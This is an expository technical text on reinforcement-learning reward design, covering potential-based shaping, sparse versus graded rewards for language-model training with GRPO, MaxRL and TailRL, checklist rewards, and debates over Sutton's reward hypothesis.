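Designers usually write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does and revise the reward, as Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their "first experiments" suggests. They rarely derive the function from theory. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues say that designing and tuning rewards is often the main challenge in reinforcement learning, and warn that a badly tuned reward can conflict with the intended behaviour or make performance erratic.

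Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results show how unreliable this process can be. On the lava task with the larger view, success rates without shaping had a standard deviation of 0.32 across runs. If a designer had trained one agent without shaping and one with the shortest-path potential, the worse method would have scored higher about one time in five, assuming normally distributed results. The best choice can also differ between tasks. With the smaller view, the shortest-path potential had the best average on the lava task and the worst on the wall task.

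Language models can now write the reward code, which speeds up the trials but does not solve these problems. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim that its generated rewards preserve the best policy. They don't have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and some include penalties for making no progress. The paper warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts, which is the same problem as adding 1 per step in the corridor example. Giving a bonus only once, for reaching a milestone, avoids the accumulation but can still change which attempts score best.

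It is safer to have a model supply the potential and ordinary code compute the difference. The best policy then stays the same even if the model's assessment of every state is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that interprets images, and improves the potential during training. These changes still leave the best policy the same if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent visited it, because the terms in between cancel. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* takes a similar approach with a language model, but its pilot experiment ran without the shaping, so it gives no evidence on whether the agent learns faster.

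Potential-based shaping cannot help a language model when the whole response is one action. Only the prompt's potential remains in the sum, so every response to that prompt has the same amount added to its reward, and GRPO removes this amount when it subtracts the group mean. Shaping needs intermediate states, which tasks with several turns provide. In such tasks, *PGPO* (2026) estimates a potential for each state from groups of attempts and uses the differences in potential between successive states to assign credit to individual turns.

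For single responses, designers have to use additions without the guarantee. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, adjust a pass-or-fail reward according to the response's length, scaled to a number s between 0 and 1. If p̂ is the share of correct responses in the group, the reward is

1 − αsp̂ for a correct response and αs(1 − p̂) for a wrong one.

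With α = 0.2 and two correct responses out of eight, correct responses receive between 0.95 and 1, with the shortest receiving the most, and wrong ones receive between 0 and 0.15, with the longest receiving the most. Since α is always below 0.5, a correct response always receives more than a wrong one. The best policy still answers correctly, but now only short correct answers are optimal. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight wrong responses without this change, but now such a group pushes the model towards longer attempts.

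Lin and colleagues compared this reward with standard GRPO on mathematics competitions. For Qwen3-14B, pass@64 on the 2025 AIME rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, and for Llama 3.2 3B, pass@64 on the 2023 AMC rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, pass@1 rose from 57.3% to 59.0% on the AMC but fell from 68.9% to 66.9% on MATH-500.

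## Rare, pass-or-fail and graded rewards

A reward of 1 or 0 records whether an answer was correct, but not how close it came. A graded reward, such as the share of unit tests that pass, also ranks the wrong answers. The extra detail is most useful when correct answers are rare, but it can steer training towards answers that are only partly right.

### The information in one reward

Information theory measures in bits how much an observer learns from a result. A result with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so unlikely results carry more. For a pass-or-fail reward with success probability p, the average is

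H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

If an answer succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries an average of 1 bit of information at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014, and the average is about 0.08 bits because 99 in 100 answers fail. The chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success probability | Bits per answer | Chance of a success in eight answers | Answers needed for an even chance of a success |
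|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 99.6% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 57% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 8% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.8% | 693 |

A graded reward with 11 equally likely levels would carry about 3.5 bits, which is the most the learner could use. The bits also have to be about the skill being trained. A reward for the length of an answer could carry just as many bits without helping the model learn mathematics.

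### Prompts that the model never solves

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive 0, as the earlier eight-response example showed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts whose answers all earn the same reward "zero-variance prompts". According to *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training stalls when the group size times the success probability p is far below 1 for most prompts. With eight answers and p = 0.01, the product is 0.08.

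Small models often fail every attempt in a group. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), 83% of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's attempts at a set of programming problems received no reward. If all the problems were equally hard, about 47% (0.83⁴) of groups of four attempts would contain only failures. The real share is probably higher, because failures cluster on the hardest problems.

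*VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from a reference model still applies when every response in a group is wrong. With no reward to oppose it, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model and may undo earlier progress on hard prompts.

A single success restores the learning signal, but *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that the update then depends heavily on that one sample. Whatever else the sample contained also becomes more likely.

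*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which gives rare successes more weight by maximising ln p instead of p. In practice, it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by that mean, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With one correct answer in eight, the advantages are +7 for the correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. In the earlier one-parameter example, this group moves θ by 0.875 under MaxRL and 0.331 under GRPO. With seven correct answers, MaxRL moves θ by only 0.125, while GRPO again moves it by 0.331. MaxRL still learns nothing from an all-wrong group. In experiments on mazes and school mathematics, it kept finding at least one correct answer for a larger share of the prompts than GRPO or RLOO did.

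### Finding a first success

Other remedies make successes more likely, so that the algorithm has some to learn from. Verma's practitioner's book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. *Self-Hinting* adds hints to the prompt during training and leaves the reward unchanged. If a hint raised the success probability from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight answers would rise from 8% to 83%. The model must then learn to succeed without the hint. *VeriGate* adds supervision of individual reasoning steps, and *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* adds written comments.

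*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) shows why sampled successes matter. It reports 18 GRPO runs on tasks that a web-browsing agent had already mastered through supervised training, and none improved on the supervised model. A second set of tasks left room to improve. The agent never managed one of them, drawing a line, when it always chose its most probable output, but it succeeded more than half the time with random sampling. On this second set, five of six configurations gained between 12 and 22 percentage points.

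### Cutting a graded score into pass or fail

Object localisation allows a direct comparison of graded and pass-or-fail rewards. A model predicts a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the left scores 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67.

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on this score and on two pass-or-fail versions of it, with pass marks of 0.5 and 0.75. The misplaced box would earn 0.67 under the original score, 1 under the 0.5 pass mark and 0 under the 0.75 pass mark. The table shows the approximate share of test images on which each model's box scored above a given level.

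| Reward in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the score is above 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 if the score is above 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| The score itself | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each pass-or-fail model did well up to its pass mark but fell behind above it, because its reward was the same for a box that barely passed and a perfect one. Sampling more boxes per image did not provide the missing information about which passing boxes were better.

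The comparison is unusually clean. The pass-or-fail models used MaxRL, and the graded one used TailRL, which applies the same principle to every possible pass mark τ at once. It maximises

∫ ln P(r > τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

If r can only be 0 or 1, P(r > τ) is the success probability for every τ, so TailRL becomes MaxRL. The difference between the rows therefore comes from the reward.

A graded reward alone is not enough, though. GRPO and RLOO also received the full overlap score, but they did worse with 1,024 boxes per image than TailRL did with 16. The same researchers trained models to find the shortest path through a maze, with partial credit for ending closer to the exit. When the starting model found a shortest path only about once in 10,000 attempts, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably, while TailRL succeeded.

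### Partial credit for tool calls

A call to an external program has several parts that can be right or wrong. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, studied calls in which the values also have to be in the user's language. If a Spanish user orders "pan sin gluten", a call for "gluten-free bread" fails. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO with three rewards:

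| Reward | How it works | Right language (%) | Whole call correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 if correct, 0 if only the language is wrong, −1 otherwise | 61.3 | 43.3 |
| By stage | Six levels from −1 to 2, according to how many stages are right | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| By argument | As above for early errors, then the average score of the individual values | 74.0 | 55.3 |

Finer rewards gave better results, but supervised fine-tuning alone reached 67.4% for whole calls. However, it lowered the model's accuracy on English mathematics questions from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged at 70.4%. The size of the gains is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 66.9% for GRPO with the by-argument reward, more than 11 points above the figure here.

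### Checklist rewards

A checklist, also called a rubric, can provide graded rewards for open-ended instructions. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. A second model, the verifier, answers them for each response, and the reward is the share of yes answers. If a prompt requires three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

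Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on IFEval, a set of prompts with automatically checkable instructions. They also trained it with a single pass-or-fail judgment of each whole response.

| Verifier size | Checklist (%) | Single judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| 120 billion parameters | 85.0 | 85.6 |

The untrained model scored 73.9%, so all four versions helped. The checklist had a clear advantage only with the smaller verifier, and partial credit may not be the only reason, because the checklist also made that verifier's judgements more accurate. The verifier recognised 87% of the individual requirements that a response met, but only 48% of the responses that met them all.

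The same measurements show where partial credit goes wrong. Suppose that a prompt has five requirements and the ideal reward is 1 for meeting all five and 0 otherwise. With the smaller verifier's measured error rates, and assuming independent errors, the average squared difference from the ideal reward is:

| Requirements met | Checklist | Single judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
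| 2 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The checklist is far better on complete responses but worse on nearly complete ones. Dash and colleagues prove that the variance of an average of K independent judgments is at most 1/(4K), so longer checklists reduce random error. Incomplete work still earns some reward, even if every judgment is right.

### Rewards for incomplete work

Partial credit can change which policy is best. Suppose a cautious policy always meets four of a task's five requirements and never the fifth, while a bolder one meets all five 60% of the time and only two otherwise. If the reward is the fraction of requirements met, the cautious policy averages 0.8 and the bolder one 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, so the policy that never completes the task scores higher. With a pass-or-fail reward, they would average 0 and 0.6.

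Training can also settle on mediocre outputs even when the reward function ranks better ones higher. Ramasubramanian and colleagues asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite slow programs. An incorrect program received a reward of 0 and a correct one received a reward equal to its speedup, so copying the original earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of the outputs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. If these rates held for every program, 71% of groups of 16 outputs would contain nothing better than a copy.

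Copying is still strongly reinforced even when the group includes a faster program. In a group of 12 incorrect outputs, three copies and one program that runs twice as fast, the mean reward is 0.31. Subtracting the mean gives each copy an advantage of +0.69 and the faster program +1.69. TailRL divides the credit for each level of reward among the outputs that exceed it, which gives each copy +0.125 and the faster program +1.125. The faster program then has nine times the weight of a copy instead of about 2.5 times.

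GRPO and RLOO ended up copying. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward was just below 1. TailRL's programs failed more often but earned 2.92 on average, so copying was not the best policy even by average reward.

Rewarding individual decisions has a related weakness. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had language models run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. When they first rewarded single decisions about restocking onions, the reward rose during training but profit over the full 90 days fell, because products share delivery trucks and cash. They then rewarded the outcome of the whole period, which led to a different problem.

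### How one crash distorts a group

Suppose that four attempts have returns of −5, −5, −5 and −65, where −65 is the penalty for a crash. With the leave-one-out baseline, each mediocre attempt is compared with the average of the other three, (−5 − 5 − 65)/3 = −25, and receives an advantage of +20. The crash receives −60. In general, the advantage of each surviving attempt is

(mediocre return − crash return)/(G − 1).

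The baseline is still unbiased, and avoiding crashes is an improvement. But the crash obscures the differences between the other three attempts. If their returns are −4, −5 and −6, their advantages are +21.3, +20 and +18.7, so training reinforces the worst of the three almost as strongly as the best. Without the crashed attempt, the advantages would be +1.5, 0 and −1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would shrink the advantages in the first example to +0.58 and −1.73, but the mediocre attempts would still have positive advantages.

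Bansal and colleagues observed this while training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They restored the simulation to a late morning in an earlier run and let the model continue from there four times. The return was the profit in thousands of dollars, but a run that crashed, meaning it ended early because of a malformed command or an overlong output, received about −65. In groups with a crash, the 26 surviving runs had an average advantage of +15.32, even though some of them finished more than $3,000 behind the earlier run.

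Over the first four updates, the share of runs that reached the end fell from 100% to 69%. The researchers suggest that the large advantages of the runs that finished had reinforced long outputs close to the limit, which made further crashes more likely. After two more updates, the share was 50% and the average output had grown from 4,181 to 10,506 tokens, although these updates also started earlier in the simulation and so covered longer stretches of it.

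The alternative was a pass-or-fail reward of 1 for a valid run that beat the earlier run's profit and 0 for anything else, so a crash and a mediocre run counted the same. On the same starting points as the first four dollar-based updates, 94% of the runs still reached the end. However, 8 of the 16 groups were all failures or all successes, so the model learned nothing from them, which is the usual drawback of pass-or-fail rewards.

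Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they also switched the advantage calculation from leave-one-out to MaxRL when they changed the reward, so this does not prove that the pass-or-fail reward prevented the crashes. It is also unclear whether the training made the agent more profitable. On a business it had not seen before, the trained agent still lost $4,495 per quarter, which was $1,489 less than the untrained model lost, with a standard error of $1,133.

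## What a single number can express

The pass-or-fail and graded rewards of the last section all reduce a designer's aim to one number. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. A designer whose agent pursues the wrong goal therefore needs a better reward function, unless the hypothesis is false and no reward function can express the intended goal.

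In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Most objections to the hypothesis reject one of these conditions.

### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Policies and environments can be random, so the preference also has to cover gambles that produce different histories with given probabilities. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, but the environment limits which gambles the agent can produce. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time step onwards, its gamble is always at least as good as the other's.

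Let A, B and C be any three gambles, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. The preference has to meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p between 0 and 1.
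4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in the 1940s that a preference meets all four exactly when one can assign each history a number, its utility u, so that the better of two gambles always has the higher expected utility. To find these numbers, one can give the best history a utility of 1 and the worst 0, then find the break-even point in condition 4 for each of the others. If a history is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best one and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7.

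Under these four conditions, the reward for a step can be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened before. The fifth condition makes it Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

To see why, set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of a history that consists of step t alone. Now put t in front of some history h and in front of the empty history. By condition 5, the gap between the two results is γ(t) times the gap between h and the empty history:

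u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) × [u(h) − 0], and therefore

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with t in front. Conversely, any preference that follows this formula meets all five conditions. This is the Markov reward theorem, and the formula has the same form as Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the usual discounted return and γ(t) = 1 gives a plain sum. A step with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, because nothing after it counts.

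The theorem gives two numbers per step, a reward and a discount, but Sutton's hypothesis uses only one. Bowling and colleagues suggest that the designer can multiply the discounts into the rewards before the agent receives them. The agent then receives one number per step, but the reward for the same step can vary with the steps before it.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already derived a similar formula from a condition they call memorylessness, under which the past never changes which of two futures is better. Their multiplier can be any positive number, including one above 1. Getting a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity, under which an earlier step leaves the gap between two futures unchanged. Their strongest condition applies when only the result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in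 gymnastics or diving. The utility of a history is then Φ(end) − Φ(start), the same total that potential-based shaping gives without discounting.

### Testing the five conditions

Completeness fails if a designer cannot compare two goods. Suppose one care robot gives a patient more privacy, another notices falls sooner, and the designer can't choose between them. If the designer considered them equally good, making the second robot notice falls one second sooner would make it the better choice. If the designer still can't choose after that change, the designer has no ranking of the two. Any reward function will rank them anyway, and that part of the ranking will come from whoever picked the numbers. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that doesn't require completeness.

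A rule that compares options on several criteria can break transitivity. Suppose a robot prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of three criteria. Route A is the fastest, then B, then C. Route B is the safest, then C, then A. Route C uses the least battery, then A, then B. The robot prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scores for the three routes can match those preferences. Few people would call this a sensible goal, so the example is a stronger objection to the rule than to the hypothesis. People's choices are often inconsistent too, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that the way people pursue a goal is distinct from the goal.

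The usual argument for independence uses two coins. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the first coin, because it gives the fruit they prefer on heads and the same chocolate on tails.

Some forms of risk aversion break this condition. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a first reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the agent should choose 0 after the toss gives 1. But if the first reward had been certain to be 1, choosing 1 again would score 2 and choosing 0 would score only 1. The right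 choice after a first reward of 1 therefore depends on whether that reward could have been 0.

Bowling and colleagues attribute a similar example to condition 5 and propose that the state record the first reward. This allows a reward function under which refusing is best after a lucky toss. But the agent would then also refuse when the first reward was certain, so the variance rule breaks independence as well. One can defend the condition by saying that an agent should never give up a sure gain merely to make its results more even.

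Absolute priorities violate continuity. Suppose a delivery robot must never trade safety for speed. Let A be ten parcels delivered safely, B nine parcels delivered safely and C an injury. The gamble pA + (1 − p)C is worse than B whenever p is below 1, because it carries some risk of injury, and better than B when p is 1. No value of p makes the gamble exactly as good as B, so no utility function can represent these preferences. A reward function can only approximate the priority. With a reward of 1 for each parcel and −10,000 for an injury, the robot will accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 to deliver one more parcel.

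The case for continuity is that absolute priorities are impractical. Every trip carries some risk, so a robot that strictly followed this priority would never leave the depot if staying there were even slightly safer. It would consider parcels only when choosing between policies with exactly the same risk.

### Coffee, tea and memory

Condition 5 is easier to break with an ordinary goal. Suppose someone wants one coffee and one tea, and a second cup of either is worth nothing. The first cup of each has a utility of 1, so coffee followed by tea has a utility of 2, and two coffees have a utility of 1. After a coffee, the gap between tea and nothing is still 1, so γ(coffee) must be 1. But the gap between another coffee and nothing has shrunk from 1 to 0, so γ(coffee) must also be 0.

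Letting the state record which drinks the person has had solves this problem. "First coffee" and "second coffee" are then different steps, with rewards of 1 and 0, and γ(t) can be 1 throughout. The same solution works for any preference that meets the first four conditions, since the state can contain the whole history if necessary. However, it makes the state space larger, which can make a table of values impractical.

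Risk aversion of the kind economists usually study is another example. Skalse and Abate compare a sure reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has a higher average reward, 5.5, but an agent whose utility for a return G is √G prefers the sure reward, which has an expected utility of 2.24 against 1.66 for the gamble. This preference is consistent with independence because the agent assigns a utility to every history and maximises the average utility. But if the agent had already collected 100, it would prefer the gamble, by 10.27 to 10.25. Condition 5 fails because the reward already collected changes which option the agent prefers.

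Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, and γ is a constant of at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot turn G into √G or any of the other standard risk-averse utilities. They note an exception for environments in which only one history leads to each state, so the state already identifies the history. In other environments, the designer can add the total so far to the state and reward each step with the increase in the square root of that total.

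A discount that varies from step to step is another solution. Suppose rewards are never negative, G is their plain sum and the utility is 1 − 2⁻ᴳ, which is also risk-averse. A step with an original reward of R then needs a new reward of 1 − 2⁻ᴿ and a discount γ(t) of 2⁻ᴿ. For two steps with R = 1, the new rewards give a return of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals the utility, 1 − 2⁻². This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes a constant discount.

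### Two acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied designers who know the environment and have a ranking of policies in mind. Finding a reward function for just one fixed policy is trivial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it is enough to give a reward of 1 for every action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. But the designer would already have to know the right action in every state.

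The difficulty begins when several policies are acceptable. Suppose that an agent passes through two states, chooses action 1 or 2 in each, and ends up in the same place whatever it does. The designer wants it to choose a different action in each state. Write V₁₂ for the value of choosing action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. If the first choice contributes x₁ or x₂ to the return and the second contributes y₁ or y₂, then

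V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁),

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂),

and so V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both "different" policies were better than both "same" policies, the first sum would have to be larger than the last. The same problem arises when a robot may go in any direction on a grid but must keep going in the direction it chose.

Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to choose action 2 twice. No reward can make the other three policies equal to each other and better than this one, because the equation would then make V₂₂ equal to theirs. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 makes all three better, with values of 2, 1 and 1, against 0 for the unacceptable policy.

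In Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts only one of them. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so a preference between histories cannot distinguish them. That seems right as long as the environment stays the same. The "different action" task violates condition 5, because action 2 is the better continuation after action 1 but the worse one after action 2. A reward of 1 for a second action that differs from the first would solve the problem, but the program that computes it has to store the first action.

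The two groups agree on the mathematics. Abel and colleagues keep the state fixed and find that some tasks have no Markov reward, while Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to extend the state. Which view is more useful depends on whether the designer can extend the state.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient way to check whether rewards can express a task. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent collects it. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and a standard program can either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. In the example, V₁₂ > V₁₁ requires y₂ > y₁, and V₂₁ > V₂₂ requires y₁ > y₂, so no rewards satisfy both.

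They applied the check to 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each kind of environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some sets had no suitable reward function, and sets whose policies differed more were less likely to have one. The problem therefore occurs outside contrived examples, but tests on random sets in tiny environments can't establish how often real designers run into it.

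### Several goals at once

Suppose a delivery van can spend the day in one village and deliver ten parcels, or drive between two villages and deliver four in each. The designer wants good service in both villages. If each parcel earns a reward of w in the first village and 1 − w in the second, splitting the day earns 4 whatever w is. Spending the whole day in the village with the higher reward per parcel earns at least 5, so no choice of w makes splitting the day best.

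A coin toss each morning would give each village five parcels a day on average, which is better than the shared day if the designer cares about averages. But no weighting ranks the coin toss above both single-village policies, because its value is the average of theirs. If the designer wants both villages to have parcels every day, only the shared day achieves that.

Skalse and Abate proved the general result for rules that rank policies by their expected returns under several reward functions. If any single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from trivial cases, this means that no single Markov reward can reproduce the rankings given by the four rules in the table. The last column gives the conditions each rule fails to meet.

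| Rule | Which policy ranks higher | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | The one with more of the first reward, with the second as a tie-breaker | Continuity |
| Max-min | The one whose lowest return is higher | Independence |
| Thresholds | The one that reaches more of the set levels | Independence |
| Constraint | The one with more of the second reward, if both have enough of the first | Independence and continuity |

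Constraints are common in practice. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others within limits. Suppose the van may cause at most one complaint a day on average. A slow route delivers 5 parcels with 1 complaint, and a fast one delivers 8 with 2. The slow route is better because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose the van stays in the depot on half of all days, with no parcels and no complaints. The slow route then averages 2.5 parcels and 0.5 complaints a day, and the fast one averages 4 parcels and 1 complaint. Both are within the limit, so the fast route is now better, which violates independence.

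A single reward may still be enough to find the best policy. With a reward of 1 for each parcel and −4 for each complaint, the slow route earns 1 and both the fast route and the depot earn 0. This correctly ranks the slow route first, but it ties the fast route with the depot even though the fast route breaks the limit. Skalse and Abate require the reward to match the whole ranking because training may stop before reaching the best policy. For a small, well-understood problem, a designer could reasonably accept a reward that only identifies the best policy.

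The penalty of 4 worked because it was between 3 and 5. Designers seldom know the right range, so many constrained algorithms adjust the penalty during training. They raise it when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is below it.

Policy-gradient methods can also handle several rewards directly. Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of U when U is a smooth function of the expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on. Each update uses a weighted sum of rewards, but the weights change as the agent improves. With U = ln J₁ + ln J₂, the weights are 1/J₁ and 1/J₂. If the van averages eight parcels for one village and two for the other, a parcel for the second village counts four times as much.

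Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start". This goal concerns what the agent could do, so two identical histories can differ in whether the agent met it. It therefore doesn't fit Bowling and colleagues' assumption that goals are preferences between histories. In any one environment, the designer can penalize the states from which the agent can't return, but those states may change if someone locks a door. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward function can express such a task in every environment.

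*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version by Skalse and Abate, presented the results as a disproof of the hypothesis. The disproof holds if goals must be expressed using a fixed state definition and a constant discount. Adding memory to the state makes the risk-averse utilities expressible, but not strict priorities, max-min goals or constraints, which violate independence or continuity.

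### Reward machines and temporal logic

A designer can supply the missing memory in a compact form. A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a small number of internal states. Events in the environment move it from one to another, and each move produces a reward. The coffee-and-tea goal needs four internal states:

| Drinks so far | Reward and next state after coffee | Reward and next state after tea |
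|---|---|---|
| None | 1, coffee only | 1, tea only |
| Coffee only | 0, no change | 1, both |
| Tea only | 1, both | 0, no change |
| Both | 0, no change | 0, no change |

The agent learns on pairs of an environment state and a machine state. With 100 environment states and four machine states, there are 400 pairs, far fewer than the number of possible histories. The reward is Markov over these pairs, so the methods of the earlier sections apply unchanged. An algorithm with access to the table can also learn faster, because after one walk to the coffee machine it can work out what the same walk would have earned in each of the other three machine states.

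Temporal logic lets a designer write the goal as a formula over time, such as "eventually coffee, and never a spill", using operators like "eventually", "always" and "until". For many such formulas, a program can construct a machine that tracks whether the history so far has satisfied or broken the formula, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. Abel and colleagues cite Michael Littman and others, who argue for this approach because it is hard to choose a numerical penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

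Formulas have drawbacks too. A formula is either satisfied or not, which leads to the problems of rare success described earlier. No finite history can confirm that something will always hold. Linear temporal logic, the most common form, describes only what happens, not what could happen, so it can't express "always be able to return". Skalse and Abate note that computation tree logic, which covers alternative futures, can express many goals of this kind.

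### Aggregates other than the sum

An agent that searches for a new medicine may need only one good molecule, so the natural way to combine its rewards is to take the maximum rather than the sum. A search that finds three molecules with scores of 0, 8 and 0 is better than one that finds scores of 3, 3 and 3, even though the first sum is lower (8 versus 9).

The designer can express the maximum as a sum of rewards if the state records the best score so far, starting from 0. Each step's reward is then the amount by which it raises that record. The first search earns 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 and the second earns 0 + 8 + 0 = 8. Without the record, an agent in a random environment can't tell whether searching further is worth the effort when it might find a 5.

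The pass@k measure is also a maximum, since one correct answer out of k is enough. With two questions and k = 2, a policy that always solves one question and never the other has an average pass@2 of 0.5. A policy that solves each question half the time has 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Both have an average success probability of 0.5, and if each answer is rewarded separately, no weighting of the two questions ranks the second policy above both of the policies that solve only one question. A reward for the pair of answers can rank it first, because it can depend on whether either answer is correct.

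Other aggregates depend on the whole distribution of returns. For example, a designer may care about the average return over the worst 5% of attempts, which distributional reinforcement learning can estimate. The average reward, discussed in the earlier section on values, is closer to a plain sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that a policy with a higher average reward than another eventually has a larger plain sum too, so their theorem also covers average reward.

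### "Reward is enough" and its critics

The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is also enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. Its example is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. The reward is simple, but the environment might require the agent to recognise pebbles, understand tides, make tools and persuade people to help if it is to collect as many as possible.

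This argument is stronger than it may look, because it doesn't require that a reward can express every goal. The pebble collector would need all those abilities even if no reward could express "one coffee and one tea". Silver and colleagues also argue that a general method is better than separate methods for multiple objectives or risk, since solving the general problem also solves the special cases. They add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

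Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They advocate reward vectors, which have a separate number for each objective. A method that can handle any number of rewards can handle one, but the reverse isn't true.

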